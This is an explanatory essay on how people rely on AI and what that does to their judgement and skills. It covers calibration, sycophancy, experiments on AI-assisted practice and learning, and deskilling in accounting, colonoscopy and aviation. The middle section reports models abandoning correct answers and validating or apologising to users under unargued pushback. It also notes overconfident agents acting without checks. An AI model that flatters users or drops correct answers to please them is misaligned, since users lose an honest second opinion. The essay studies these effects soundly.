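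A good explanation doesn't guarantee good advice, either. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had language models try to speed up programs and tune the settings for training other models. In the task where the models could observe little of what caused the results, their changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. In the task where they could observe a lot, their explanations were correct 30 points more often than their changes worked. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. So the developer whose program crashed when two people logged in can't infer from a working repair that the AI found the cause, or from a correct diagnosis that the repair will work.

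### How sure the AI sounds

Stated confidence should tell a user which answers to doubt. For this the AI must be calibrated, so that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot gives a confidence level with each of 250 answers, and somebody then checks them all:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| **80%** | 100 | 70 | 70% |
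| **95%** | 100 | 80 | 80% |

The chatbot is well calibrated when it states 60% and overconfident otherwise. Researchers often summarise this as the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group counted by its size:

(50 × 0 + 100 × 10 + 100 × 15) / 250 = 10 percentage points

Stated confidence can have a low error without being useful. The chatbot is right on 180 of the 250 answers, or 72%, so it could bring the error down to zero by stating 72% every time, but then nobody could tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. A second measure, the *area under the curve* (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. The chatbot in the table gets about 0.60.

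Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people are poor at judging from a model's explanation whether its answer is right. Participants read a model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users normally don't see. The models' probabilities had an AUC (a measure of how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.75 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for people's estimates. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are now old, so the exact gap may have changed.

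Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People adjusted their confidence accordingly. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and when they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful helps a doctor who can order another scan much more than it helps someone who has to answer anyway and has no better source.

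Later findings on how models word their uncertainty are mixed. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that a model's first-person expressions of uncertainty can make people rely on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which uncertainty cues reduced overreliance or helped people catch errors. In another experiment it summarises, marking individual uncertain words reduced overreliance but didn't reliably help people follow the AI when they should.

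In the LSAT experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, when people saw the AI's probabilities as well as its answer, they corrected 35.0% of its mistakes instead of 27.5%, but agreed with only 55.0% of its right answers instead of 62.5%. Both changes were 7.5 points, so the probabilities seem to have made people warier of all the AI's answers without helping them tell which were wrong. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that matching a justification's wording to the model's confidence didn't help raters catch errors.

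Confident wording can do harm that users don't notice. In Park and colleagues' experiment, phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to spot flaws in the reasoning, but didn't change how much they said they trusted the AI.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration underlies many failures that researchers usually study separately. For example, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o may choose 7 more than 60% of the time instead of 10%. Poor calibration matters most for AI agents because they repeatedly decide whether to act, check a result or ask for help. An overconfident agent may act without checking a result before a user can question it.

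### What happens when a user objects

A user who doubts an answer can simply say so. With a human expert this is often informative, because someone who knows the subject will usually defend a right answer and look again at a shaky one. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, studied how AI models respond, using six types of challenge:

- *Factual correction:* "That's completely false."
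- *Evidence:* "That's baseless."
- *Competence:* "Your reasoning is flawed."
- *Established knowledge:* "That contradicts standard interpretations."
- *Role:* "You're not qualified to advise on this."
- *Accountability:* "That advice could cause real harm."

Researchers put simulated challenges to 14 models and collected 32,340 replies. An AI model then labelled each reply by what it did with the original claim, whose authority it appealed to, how it treated the user, and what support it offered. Models kept their claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in 1.5%. Yet 85% of replies validated the user, for example with praise or an apology, and only 2% openly resisted.

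Whether the model apologised had little to do with whether it changed its position. It kept its original claim in 59% of the replies that contained an apology, compared with 68% of those without one. Someone who reads "I apologise" and skims the rest could easily think the AI has corrected itself when it has repeated the same answer.

Some challenges got models to drop their claims more often than others, and not always for good reasons. When models had given advice, telling them that they weren't qualified made them 6.7 percentage points less likely than average to keep it, while attacking the evidence for the advice made them 9.4 points more likely to keep it. Models also differed in how often they dropped a claim. GPT-5.2 did so in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

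These figures describe responses to a single objection that came with no argument. The labels are approximate, since two people who labelled the same replies agreed on what happened to the claim only 69% of the time, mostly because it is hard to tell when a claim has been softened. But about 96% of first answers to factual questions were correct, so a model that backed down on one was usually abandoning a correct answer. If a model with that accuracy backed down 40% of the time whether or not it was right, in 100 conversations it would abandon about 38 correct answers and fewer than two wrong ones. A user who assumed that the first answer was wrong because the model backed down would nearly always be mistaken.

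### Why an agreeable AI is a poor second opinion

*Sycophancy* is agreeing with users to please them. Alnasser and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who trace it partly to training on human preferences, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable response to an accurate one. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

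To see what this does to a second opinion, take again the person who is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the AI that is right on 90%, with independent errors. The person says what they think and asks the AI whether it agrees. On 1,000 questions, one would expect:

| When the AI disagrees, it gives way | Questions on which it ends up agreeing | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 660 | 630 (95%) |
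| **Half the time** | 830 | 665 (80%) |
| **Always** | 1,000 | 700 (70%) |

An honest AI's agreement should raise the person's confidence from 70% to 95%. If the AI always defers to the person, its agreement should leave their confidence at 70%, because it would have agreed with whatever they said. The AI has the same knowledge in both cases, but in the second none of it reaches the person. If they feel reassured anyway, they are worse off than with no second opinion.

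The AI's objections remain just as reliable, however. In the middle row it still disagrees on 170 questions and is right on 135 of them, or 79%, the same share as when it never gives way. This assumes that it gives way equally often whether it is right or wrong. The user of an agreeable AI should therefore discount its praise but still take its criticism seriously. Better still, they can ask the question without revealing their own view, so that the AI can't simply agree with it.

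An AI that never changed its answer would be just as bad for a user who had found a real mistake. Users need an AI that changes its answer when given a good reason, but not when simply told "That's completely false". Alnasser and colleagues' challenges contained no reasons, so keeping the claim in 65% of replies shows some resistance to pressure but doesn't show whether the models would have changed their answer in response to a good argument.

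### Which signals suit a tool, an oracle and a partner

Someone using AI as a tool benefits from an explanation that makes checking quicker, like the highlighted route through the maze. They can also use stated confidence to decide which answers to check first, even when it is badly calibrated. A user with time to check only 50 of the 250 answers in the calibration table would expect to find 14 mistakes by choosing at random, but would find 20 by choosing the answers with 60% confidence.

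For someone using an AI as an oracle, its stated confidence is the most important signal. If a traveller asks a chatbot whether they need a visa and it states only 70% confidence in its answer, they should contact the embassy before they book. A fluent explanation is the signal most likely to mislead them, because they can't check it and it tends to make them more confident whether the answer is right or wrong. A second source is more useful than an explanation, provided that it is consulted without being shown the first answer and doesn't share the first source's mistakes.

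When the AI is a partner, its response to an objection matters most. The student who objected that people usually take a disease test because they have symptoms can check whether the AI conceded for the right reason. They could next make a bad objection, such as that the test must be reliable because hospitals use it, and see whether the AI concedes that too.

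## How AI help during practice affects learning

Two students can hand in the same correct answer of 7.5% to a problem about a disease test, even if one did much of the reasoning while arguing with an AI and the other copied the answer. The difference shows only when they meet a new problem without the AI, so several research teams have tested people first with AI help and then without it.

### How practice builds skill

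Suppose a pupil has to add 2/3 and 1/4. She adds the numerators and the denominators and gets 3/7. She notices that 3/7 is smaller than 2/3, so it can't be the sum. She works out that she has been adding thirds to quarters as if they were the same size, turns both into twelfths and gets 11/12. She is less likely to make the mistake again, and if she does, she knows a way to catch it. Another pupil asks a chatbot and gets 11/12 at once. He may read the explanation, but he hasn't made, noticed or fixed a mistake himself.

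Psychologists had good evidence that these steps matter well before chatbots existed. *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes the *generation effect*, in which people benefit more in the long run from producing an answer or a procedure themselves than from being shown it. Trying to recall something also tends to work better than rereading it, and even a failed attempt can make later study more effective.

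Bjork and Bjork use the term *desirable difficulties* for obstacles like these, which slow people down during practice but help them remember the material and use it in new situations. Mixing different kinds of problem is another example. In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor, people learned formulas for the volumes of various solids. A week later, those who had practised them in mixed order solved 63% of new problems, compared with 20% for those who had practised one formula at a time.

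Some difficulties don't help people learn. A pupil who doesn't know what a denominator is could work on a fractions problem all afternoon and learn nothing, because she lacks the background to solve it. *Does Memory Accessibility Affect How Much We Learn from Studying?* gives multitasking as another example of a difficulty that impairs learning. AI help could therefore improve learning or harm it, depending on which difficulties it removes. A chatbot that explains denominators to the pupil probably helps her. If it just gives her the answer, she has no reason to find out what went wrong.

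### Why practice scores mislead

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in what someone knows or can do, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. One can rise while the other falls, and the conditions that produce the most errors in practice sometimes produce the most learning.

Learners tend to judge how much they are learning by how well they perform during practice. Kornell and Bjork had people study six paintings by each of 12 artists, either one artist at a time or with the artists mixed together. Mixing made people better at recognising who had painted new pictures, yet most of them thought studying one artist at a time had worked better, presumably because it had felt easier.

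AI makes it even easier to mistake a good practice score for learning, because the score can now rise without the learner doing the work. Teachers have the same problem, since twenty perfect homework sheets could mean that the students understand fractions or that they used a chatbot.

### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), one of the four main studies, involved nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

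The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. A third group had a guided tutor, which was GPT-4 with extra instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers. Adjusted for earlier grades and other differences, the average marks out of 100 were:

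| | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Books and notes** | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| **Open chatbot** | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| **Guided tutor** | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students with the open chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same as students without AI in the exam. A school that looked only at practice marks would have judged both systems highly effective.

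Given the margin of error that Bastani and colleagues report, the true loss could be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, rather than exactly the estimated 17%. For the guided tutor, the range is from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, so the trial found no harm from it but can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. The guided tutor also differed from the open chatbot in two ways, since it had the right answers and withheld them, and the trial can't separate the effects of these differences.

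Neither group of AI users accurately judged how the AI had affected them. The students with the open chatbot didn't think they had done worse or learned less. The students with the guided tutor wrongly thought they had done significantly better in the exam than they would have without it.

Adults who program for a living show a similar loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. (A library is a collection of ready-made code.) Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The averages were 50% for engineers who had used AI and 67% for the others, as Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?*

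The engineers with AI gained little in return. They finished slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They all completed the second task, however, while four of the 26 engineers without AI failed to finish it in the 35 minutes allowed.

### Two trials with fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online trials with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, and some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had to attempt three more problems alone. Those who had practised with AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for those who had practised without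 it.

That gap is much less impressive given who was excluded from the analysis. To screen out people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with GPT-5 could pass this test without knowing any fractions. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 people with it. The AI group therefore probably kept many people who were bad at fractions, while similar people were removed from the comparison group.

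To lose the same share of people as the comparison group, the AI group would have had to lose about 44 more. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, which is plausible for people who can't do fractions, the rest of the AI group averaged about 75%, slightly better than the comparison group. The unequal loss of participants could therefore account for the whole result, so the first trial shows very little by itself.

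Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and designed the second trial to avoid it. 667 people first solved three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those answers to decide whom to exclude. They excluded 12% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away at the same point as the AI, so that both groups lost a source of help.

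The people who had practised with AI now solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. This six-point gap is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.019), and a similar gap remained among people who had got all three easy problems right (78% against 85%). The six-point gap is about a third of the size of the gap in the first trial, but it is the better figure to quote from these experiments.

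Although Liu and colleagues describe the result as an impairment, the trial doesn't show that AI made people worse at fractions than they had been before. The final problems were mostly harder than the easy ones at the start, so the two scores aren't comparable. The likelier explanation is that the comparison group learned more from its practice. Everyone had seen one of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, a few minutes earlier, and people who had worked it out for themselves had a better chance of solving it again.

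### Lost practice or lost effort?

People might do worse after AI help because they missed the practice, because the AI taught them something false, or because they stopped trying. The experiments give some evidence about each.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students in the Turkish school were mostly copying from the open chatbot. When the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", students' most common message, it was right only 51% of the time, and its errors lowered students' practice marks. If the chatbot had taught students faulty methods, they should have done worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where it had most often made errors of logic, but they did not. Arithmetic slips also lowered practice marks about as much as errors of logic did, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the slips.

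I find this persuasive about the practice marks but less so about the exam. The estimates are rough. Copying should have been the only danger on problems that the chatbot always got right. The exam loss on those problems was 3.5 marks out of 100, which the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish from zero.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and found that AI users may have missed out on practice because they ran into fewer errors. The typical engineer in the group without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of the errors that AI users avoided were instructive. For example, Python gives a warning when a programmer starts an operation but forgets to tell the program to wait for it. Fixing the cause requires learning how Trio handles waiting, which the quiz also tested. The gap between the groups was widest on questions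 about finding faults in code, the skill people need to check an AI's work.

More errors aren't always better, though. In a pilot study, engineers without AI lost time to ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints to the main experiment to remove this undesirable difficulty. Typing out the AI's code by hand seems to have been another, since it took longer than pasting the code and the people who did it scored no better on the quiz.

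The evidence that people stop trying comes from Liu and colleagues, who let participants skip any problem. The third trial used reading instead of fractions. Each question presented two short texts, such as a case against calling esports a sport and a reply to it, and asked how the second writer would respond to the first. Participants did five questions with or without AI and then three alone. The results on the final questions in all three trials were:

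| | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fractions, first trial** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **Fractions, second trial** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **Reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The skip rates in the first trial have the same dropout problem as the scores. In the second trial, the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.24). The main support for a general loss of persistence therefore comes from the reading trial, which had 168 participants and found a clear difference (*p* = 0.008). In that trial, Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts in that time.

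The reading result probably reflects effort more than skill, because few adults become noticeably better readers by answering five questions. Skipping explains roughly half of the gap, which shrinks from 13 points to about seven on the questions people attempted. Some of the rest may reflect learning, because the questions followed a pattern that people who answered the first five themselves could have picked up.

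Liu and colleagues suggest that once an AI has finished several tasks in seconds, doing the next one alone feels longer than it should. That may be right, but their participants also had very little reason to persist. They earned the same fee whatever they did, and they had just lost, without warning, an AI that answered everything. The Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades, so missed practice probably explains their worse results better than lack of effort alone.

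### What people ask the AI for

In the second fractions trial, 61% of the people with AI said they mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. The 12% who didn't use the AI solved 89%.

Participants chose how to use the AI, so these groups may have differed from the start. The 89% strongly suggests that they did. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the comparison group, despite practising under much the same conditions. The AI can't have taught them anything, since they hadn't used it, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated. All the groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start, but so few easy problems can't distinguish people very finely.

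Random assignment allows a rough correction for this, because the comparison group should contain about the same mix of people who would have asked the AI for answers, asked it for hints, or not used it. If AI made no difference to those who asked for hints or didn't use it, those who asked for answers would have solved about 75% without it. They solved 65%, so the AI would have lowered their score by about ten percentage points. Asking for answers still looks harmful, though slightly less so than a direct comparison with the other groups suggests.

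Shen and Tamkin sorted the engineers who had AI into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Had the AI write all the code** | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| **Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding** | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| **Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code** | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| **Asked only about concepts** | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
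| **Asked for code together with explanations** | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| **Had the AI write code, then asked about it** | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The engineers in the last three rows did about as well as, or better than, those without AI, who averaged 67%. The engineers who handed all the coding to the AI finished only three or four minutes sooner than the average engineer without AI. Those who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least, perhaps because they ran into many errors but let the AI resolve them.

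Each row of the table covers only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little, and the 86% comes from two people who might have done well anyway. The contrast between the top and bottom halves of the table is large enough to take more seriously. It also supports the idea that "oracle" and "partner" describe a way of working. The engineers who scored 86% would have been hard to tell apart from those who scored 39% for the first few minutes, because both groups had the AI write the code, but the higher-scoring group then asked what the code did.

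In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how often people use AI from how much thinking they do themselves. In their trial, 124 people worked on logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and then alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object. The help was simulated and never wrong.

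A solved puzzle earned one point. For one group each request cost 0.1 points, and for another it cost 0.18. A third group had no help. Wu and colleagues measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute, and compared the last phase with the first:

| | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 0 | 1.95 |
| **Expensive help** | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| **Cheap help** | 6.67 | 1.32 |

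The groups' gains fell in the order one would expect if help reduced learning, but the evidence is weak. A difference as large as the one between cheap help and no help would turn up by chance about one time in five. In the last phase, all three groups were equally accurate. The clearest difference was in speed. People who had received cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had received none.

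Wu and colleagues then measured the share of time on each puzzle that each person spent working before first asking for help. Someone who thinks for three minutes and then asks twice scores higher on this measure than someone who asks once immediately. People who worked alone for longer improved more, after adjusting for initial skill. The number of requests did not predict improvement. One extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy later and 2.5% less time per puzzle.

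This result fits the other experiments, but it is weak evidence. The estimated range for the effect only just excludes zero, and nobody assigned people to think for longer. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did. Some of them presumably didn't need it because they were already learning to solve the puzzles, in which case working alone was partly a sign of learning rather than a cause of it.

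The puzzles also show that assisted scores are a misleading guide to how well people do alone. When Wu and colleagues used results from the middle phase to predict people's later performance without help, they overestimated those who had asked for help and underestimated those who hadn't. An employer who promotes whoever does best with AI would misjudge employees' unaided ability in the same way.

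### Why surveys can't settle the question

Surveys cover far more people than these experiments, and in many of them, including the student survey by Choudhuri and colleagues, heavier users of AI do worse. Shen and Tamkin cite a similar survey by Gerlich, who found in 2025 that frequent users of AI had weaker critical thinking. They point out that such surveys may not show what caused what.

Weak skills may lead students to use AI, rather than the other way around. In a programming course that Poitras and colleagues followed for a semester, students with weaker coding skills were more likely to turn to AI. That alone can produce a gap in marks between users and non-users. Suppose that half of a group of 100 students are weak and average 50 marks, while the other half are strong and average 70. If 40 of the weak students and 20 of the strong ones use AI, and it has no effect on anybody's marks,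 the users will average about 57 marks and the non-users 65. A survey would find this eight-point gap, which could be mistaken for evidence that AI lowers grades.

The bias can also go the other way. If the most diligent students are the first to try new software, a survey could make a chatbot that harms learning look helpful.

Surveys are still useful for finding out how many students ask AI for answers when unsupervised, which matters because the experiments suggest that this habit causes most of the harm to learning. According to FutureEd, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use its chatbot to get answers. In an article on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper on mathematics students, FutureEd adds that no single study has settled how much students use AI for schoolwork or how much it harms them.

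### From one hour to several years

All four experiments tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. By Soderstrom and Bjork's definition, such tests measure something closer to performance than to learning. Nobody knows whether the Turkish students' 17% loss would have grown, shrunk or vanished by the following week. Research on desirable difficulties gives some reason to expect growth, because the benefits of harder practice often appear only after a delay. But the students also had teachers, homework and ordinary lessons to help them make up the loss, and the sessions covered only about 15% of that term's mathematics.

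Students in the Turkish trial showed little sign of learning to use AI better. Over four sessions, most of those with the open chatbot kept asking for answers, even though the exams counted towards their grades. They didn't believe they were learning less, so they had no reason to change. People could still learn to use AI better over several years. For example, a student who fails an exam after copying from a chatbot might start to ask for hints.

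The harm could also build up. Someone who never gets comfortable with fractions will struggle with algebra, which could feed the cycle of delegation that Choudhuri and colleagues propose. The worry is sensible, but no experiment here followed anyone long enough to observe this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference in effects between shorter and longer periods of AI use. This is weak reassurance, because a real difference could have gone undetected.

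Some workers seem to learn from AI on the job. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a study of 5,172 customer support agents who received suggested replies from an AI. When the system went down, they kept some of their productivity gains. The agents could see how each customer reacted, while a pupil who copies an answer gets no such feedback. The results from schools and coding tasks may therefore not apply to every job, and they are even weaker evidence on whether professionals lose skills they already have.

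AI systems have also improved since the chatbot experiments, which used GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5, so a student who copies from a current model will copy fewer mistakes. This should raise the student's practice marks, but the student still won't be doing the practice. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents that write whole programs to reduce learning further. Some of their participants spent several minutes deciding what to ask the assistant and may have learned something from doing so, but an agent needs much less input from the user.

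Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that current data can't show whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Companies can see how people use AI but not how well they perform without it, and experiments measure unassisted ability only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking people's usage records to independent tests, with their consent, and running experiments that vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or evaluation.

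In a long study of this kind, it would be hard to keep the comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did under stricter instructions.

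## Loss of skill among experienced professionals

*Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. It can happen to a professional who starts using AI after 20 years of work, whereas a pupil who copies from a chatbot may never learn to add fractions at all. Deskilling is harder to study than a failure to learn, because researchers have to know how well the same people worked before they had the AI, and few employers keep such records.

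For *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) interviewed two accountants at a Finnish firm whose experiences show the difference between losing a skill and never learning it. Both used software that calculated how much value assets such as cars and machinery had lost, and that filled in the tax forms. One had done these calculations by hand before the software arrived but forgot how, while the other had never learned to. Both struggled when the firm dropped the software in 2015.

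### What the accountants had forgotten

The software followed fixed rules and was not AI, but the accountants used it much as people use an oracle. They rarely opened the feature that explained its calculations. They noticed no mistakes, one of them called the software "so perfect," and the tax office had no complaints about its reports.

Nobody noticed the lost knowledge while the software was running. When the firm chose a replacement, the accountants couldn't say which features it needed, because they didn't know everything the old program did. The new system didn't reconcile the accounts with the tax returns. The accountants discovered this only when the balance sheet stopped adding up, and by then nobody had done the reconciliation for two years.

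They recovered by studying the regulations, taking courses and working backwards from the old program's reports, and the firm hired consultants for the hardest cases. Their loss was therefore expensive but not permanent. The evidence comes from interviews rather than tests, and only three employees had used both systems. It is also unclear how long the skill took to fade. According to the 2018 paper, the firm used the software for over a decade, but *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) dates its adoption to 2008, which would mean about seven years of use.

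### Fewer growths found after AI arrived

The best-known evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on it was active on some days and not on others. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after:

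| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | 795 | 28.4% |
| **After AI, system off** | 648 | 22.4% |
| **After AI, system on** | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall in unassisted examinations is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.009), though the true fall could be from about two to ten points. It remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

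A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres had room for more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the study's examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 after. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each inspection took. The new patients may also have had fewer growths. The fall was 15 points among the five female doctors but only three among the 14 men, so a few individuals may account for much of it.

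The examinations with the AI on are a reason to take a change in patients seriously as an explanation. An earlier randomised trial found that this system raises detection by about a fifth. If it did so in Poland, a rate of 25.3% with AI implies about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% the doctors achieved. Patients with fewer growths could therefore explain all three figures without any loss of skill. Deskilling could also explain them, but only if the doctors had become less careful even when the AI was on.

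The doctors did almost as many unassisted examinations after the AI arrived as before, so if they did get worse, forgetting is an unlikely reason. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when an AI was marking growths. Missing a growth through inattention harms the patient as much as missing it through lost skill, but inattention should be easier to reverse.

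The researchers first told The Hospitalist that the result "points to a genuine change in behavior", but later, in a reply to published letters, they described the study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials. One of those letters, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), proposes a more favorable interpretation called "skill reallocation". Doctors who rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. This is possible, but nobody measured such gains, and even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they started using it.

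### Later studies of colonoscopy

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, which was not clearly better than at the start once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination.

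Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any deskilling might therefore wear off once doctors stop using AI. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) also studied doctors who worked both with and without AI, and found no decline in their unassisted detection over three years.

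Neither study rules out deskilling. The doctors in Okumura and colleagues' study could have improved over three years for other reasons, which would hide a loss. The Norwegian results are compatible with a fall among experienced doctors from 28% to about 23%. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest polyps. A loss may be most likely there, since the Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. And because AI didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors, they may never have come to depend on it.

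A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. Yet Lenharo reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

### When the autopilot switches off

Aviation faced this problem long before medicine did. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, and the crew needed only to hold it steady by hand. Instead, one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. The crew did not recover, and all 228 people on board died.

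Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' 2023 paper cites an analysis by Oliver and colleagues that links such crashes to skills eroded by automation. But French investigators found that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Like the accountant who never learned the calculations, the crew may therefore have never learned some of the skills they lacked, in which case refresher practice couldn't have restored them.

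### How lost skill makes delegation look safer

The 2023 paper draws on the accountants' story to explain how skills erode in general. Handing a tedious task to software brings immediate relief. As people come to trust the software, they stop following the steps, keeping up with the rules and checking the results. Their skill fades, which makes doing the task by hand even more of a burden and gives them more reason to rely on the software.

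When the automation makes mistakes, the loop can be worse. Suppose an AI makes ten mistakes in every 200 reports. An experienced checker who catches eight of them sees the AI fail 4% of the time. If the checker gets out of practice and catches only two, they see it fail 1% of the time. The AI hasn't improved, but it now appears to fail a quarter as often, so checking less seems sensible to the checker. Keeping a written record of the AI's errors wouldn't help, because the checker can record only the errors they notice.

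### A model in which small differences grow

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a similar loop mathematically. Their model tracks a person's skill, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks that the person delegates to AI, *p*. The AI has a fixed skill, θₐ. The two quantities change at these rates:

change in θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − θ) − Δ*p*θ]

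change in *p* = κ*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

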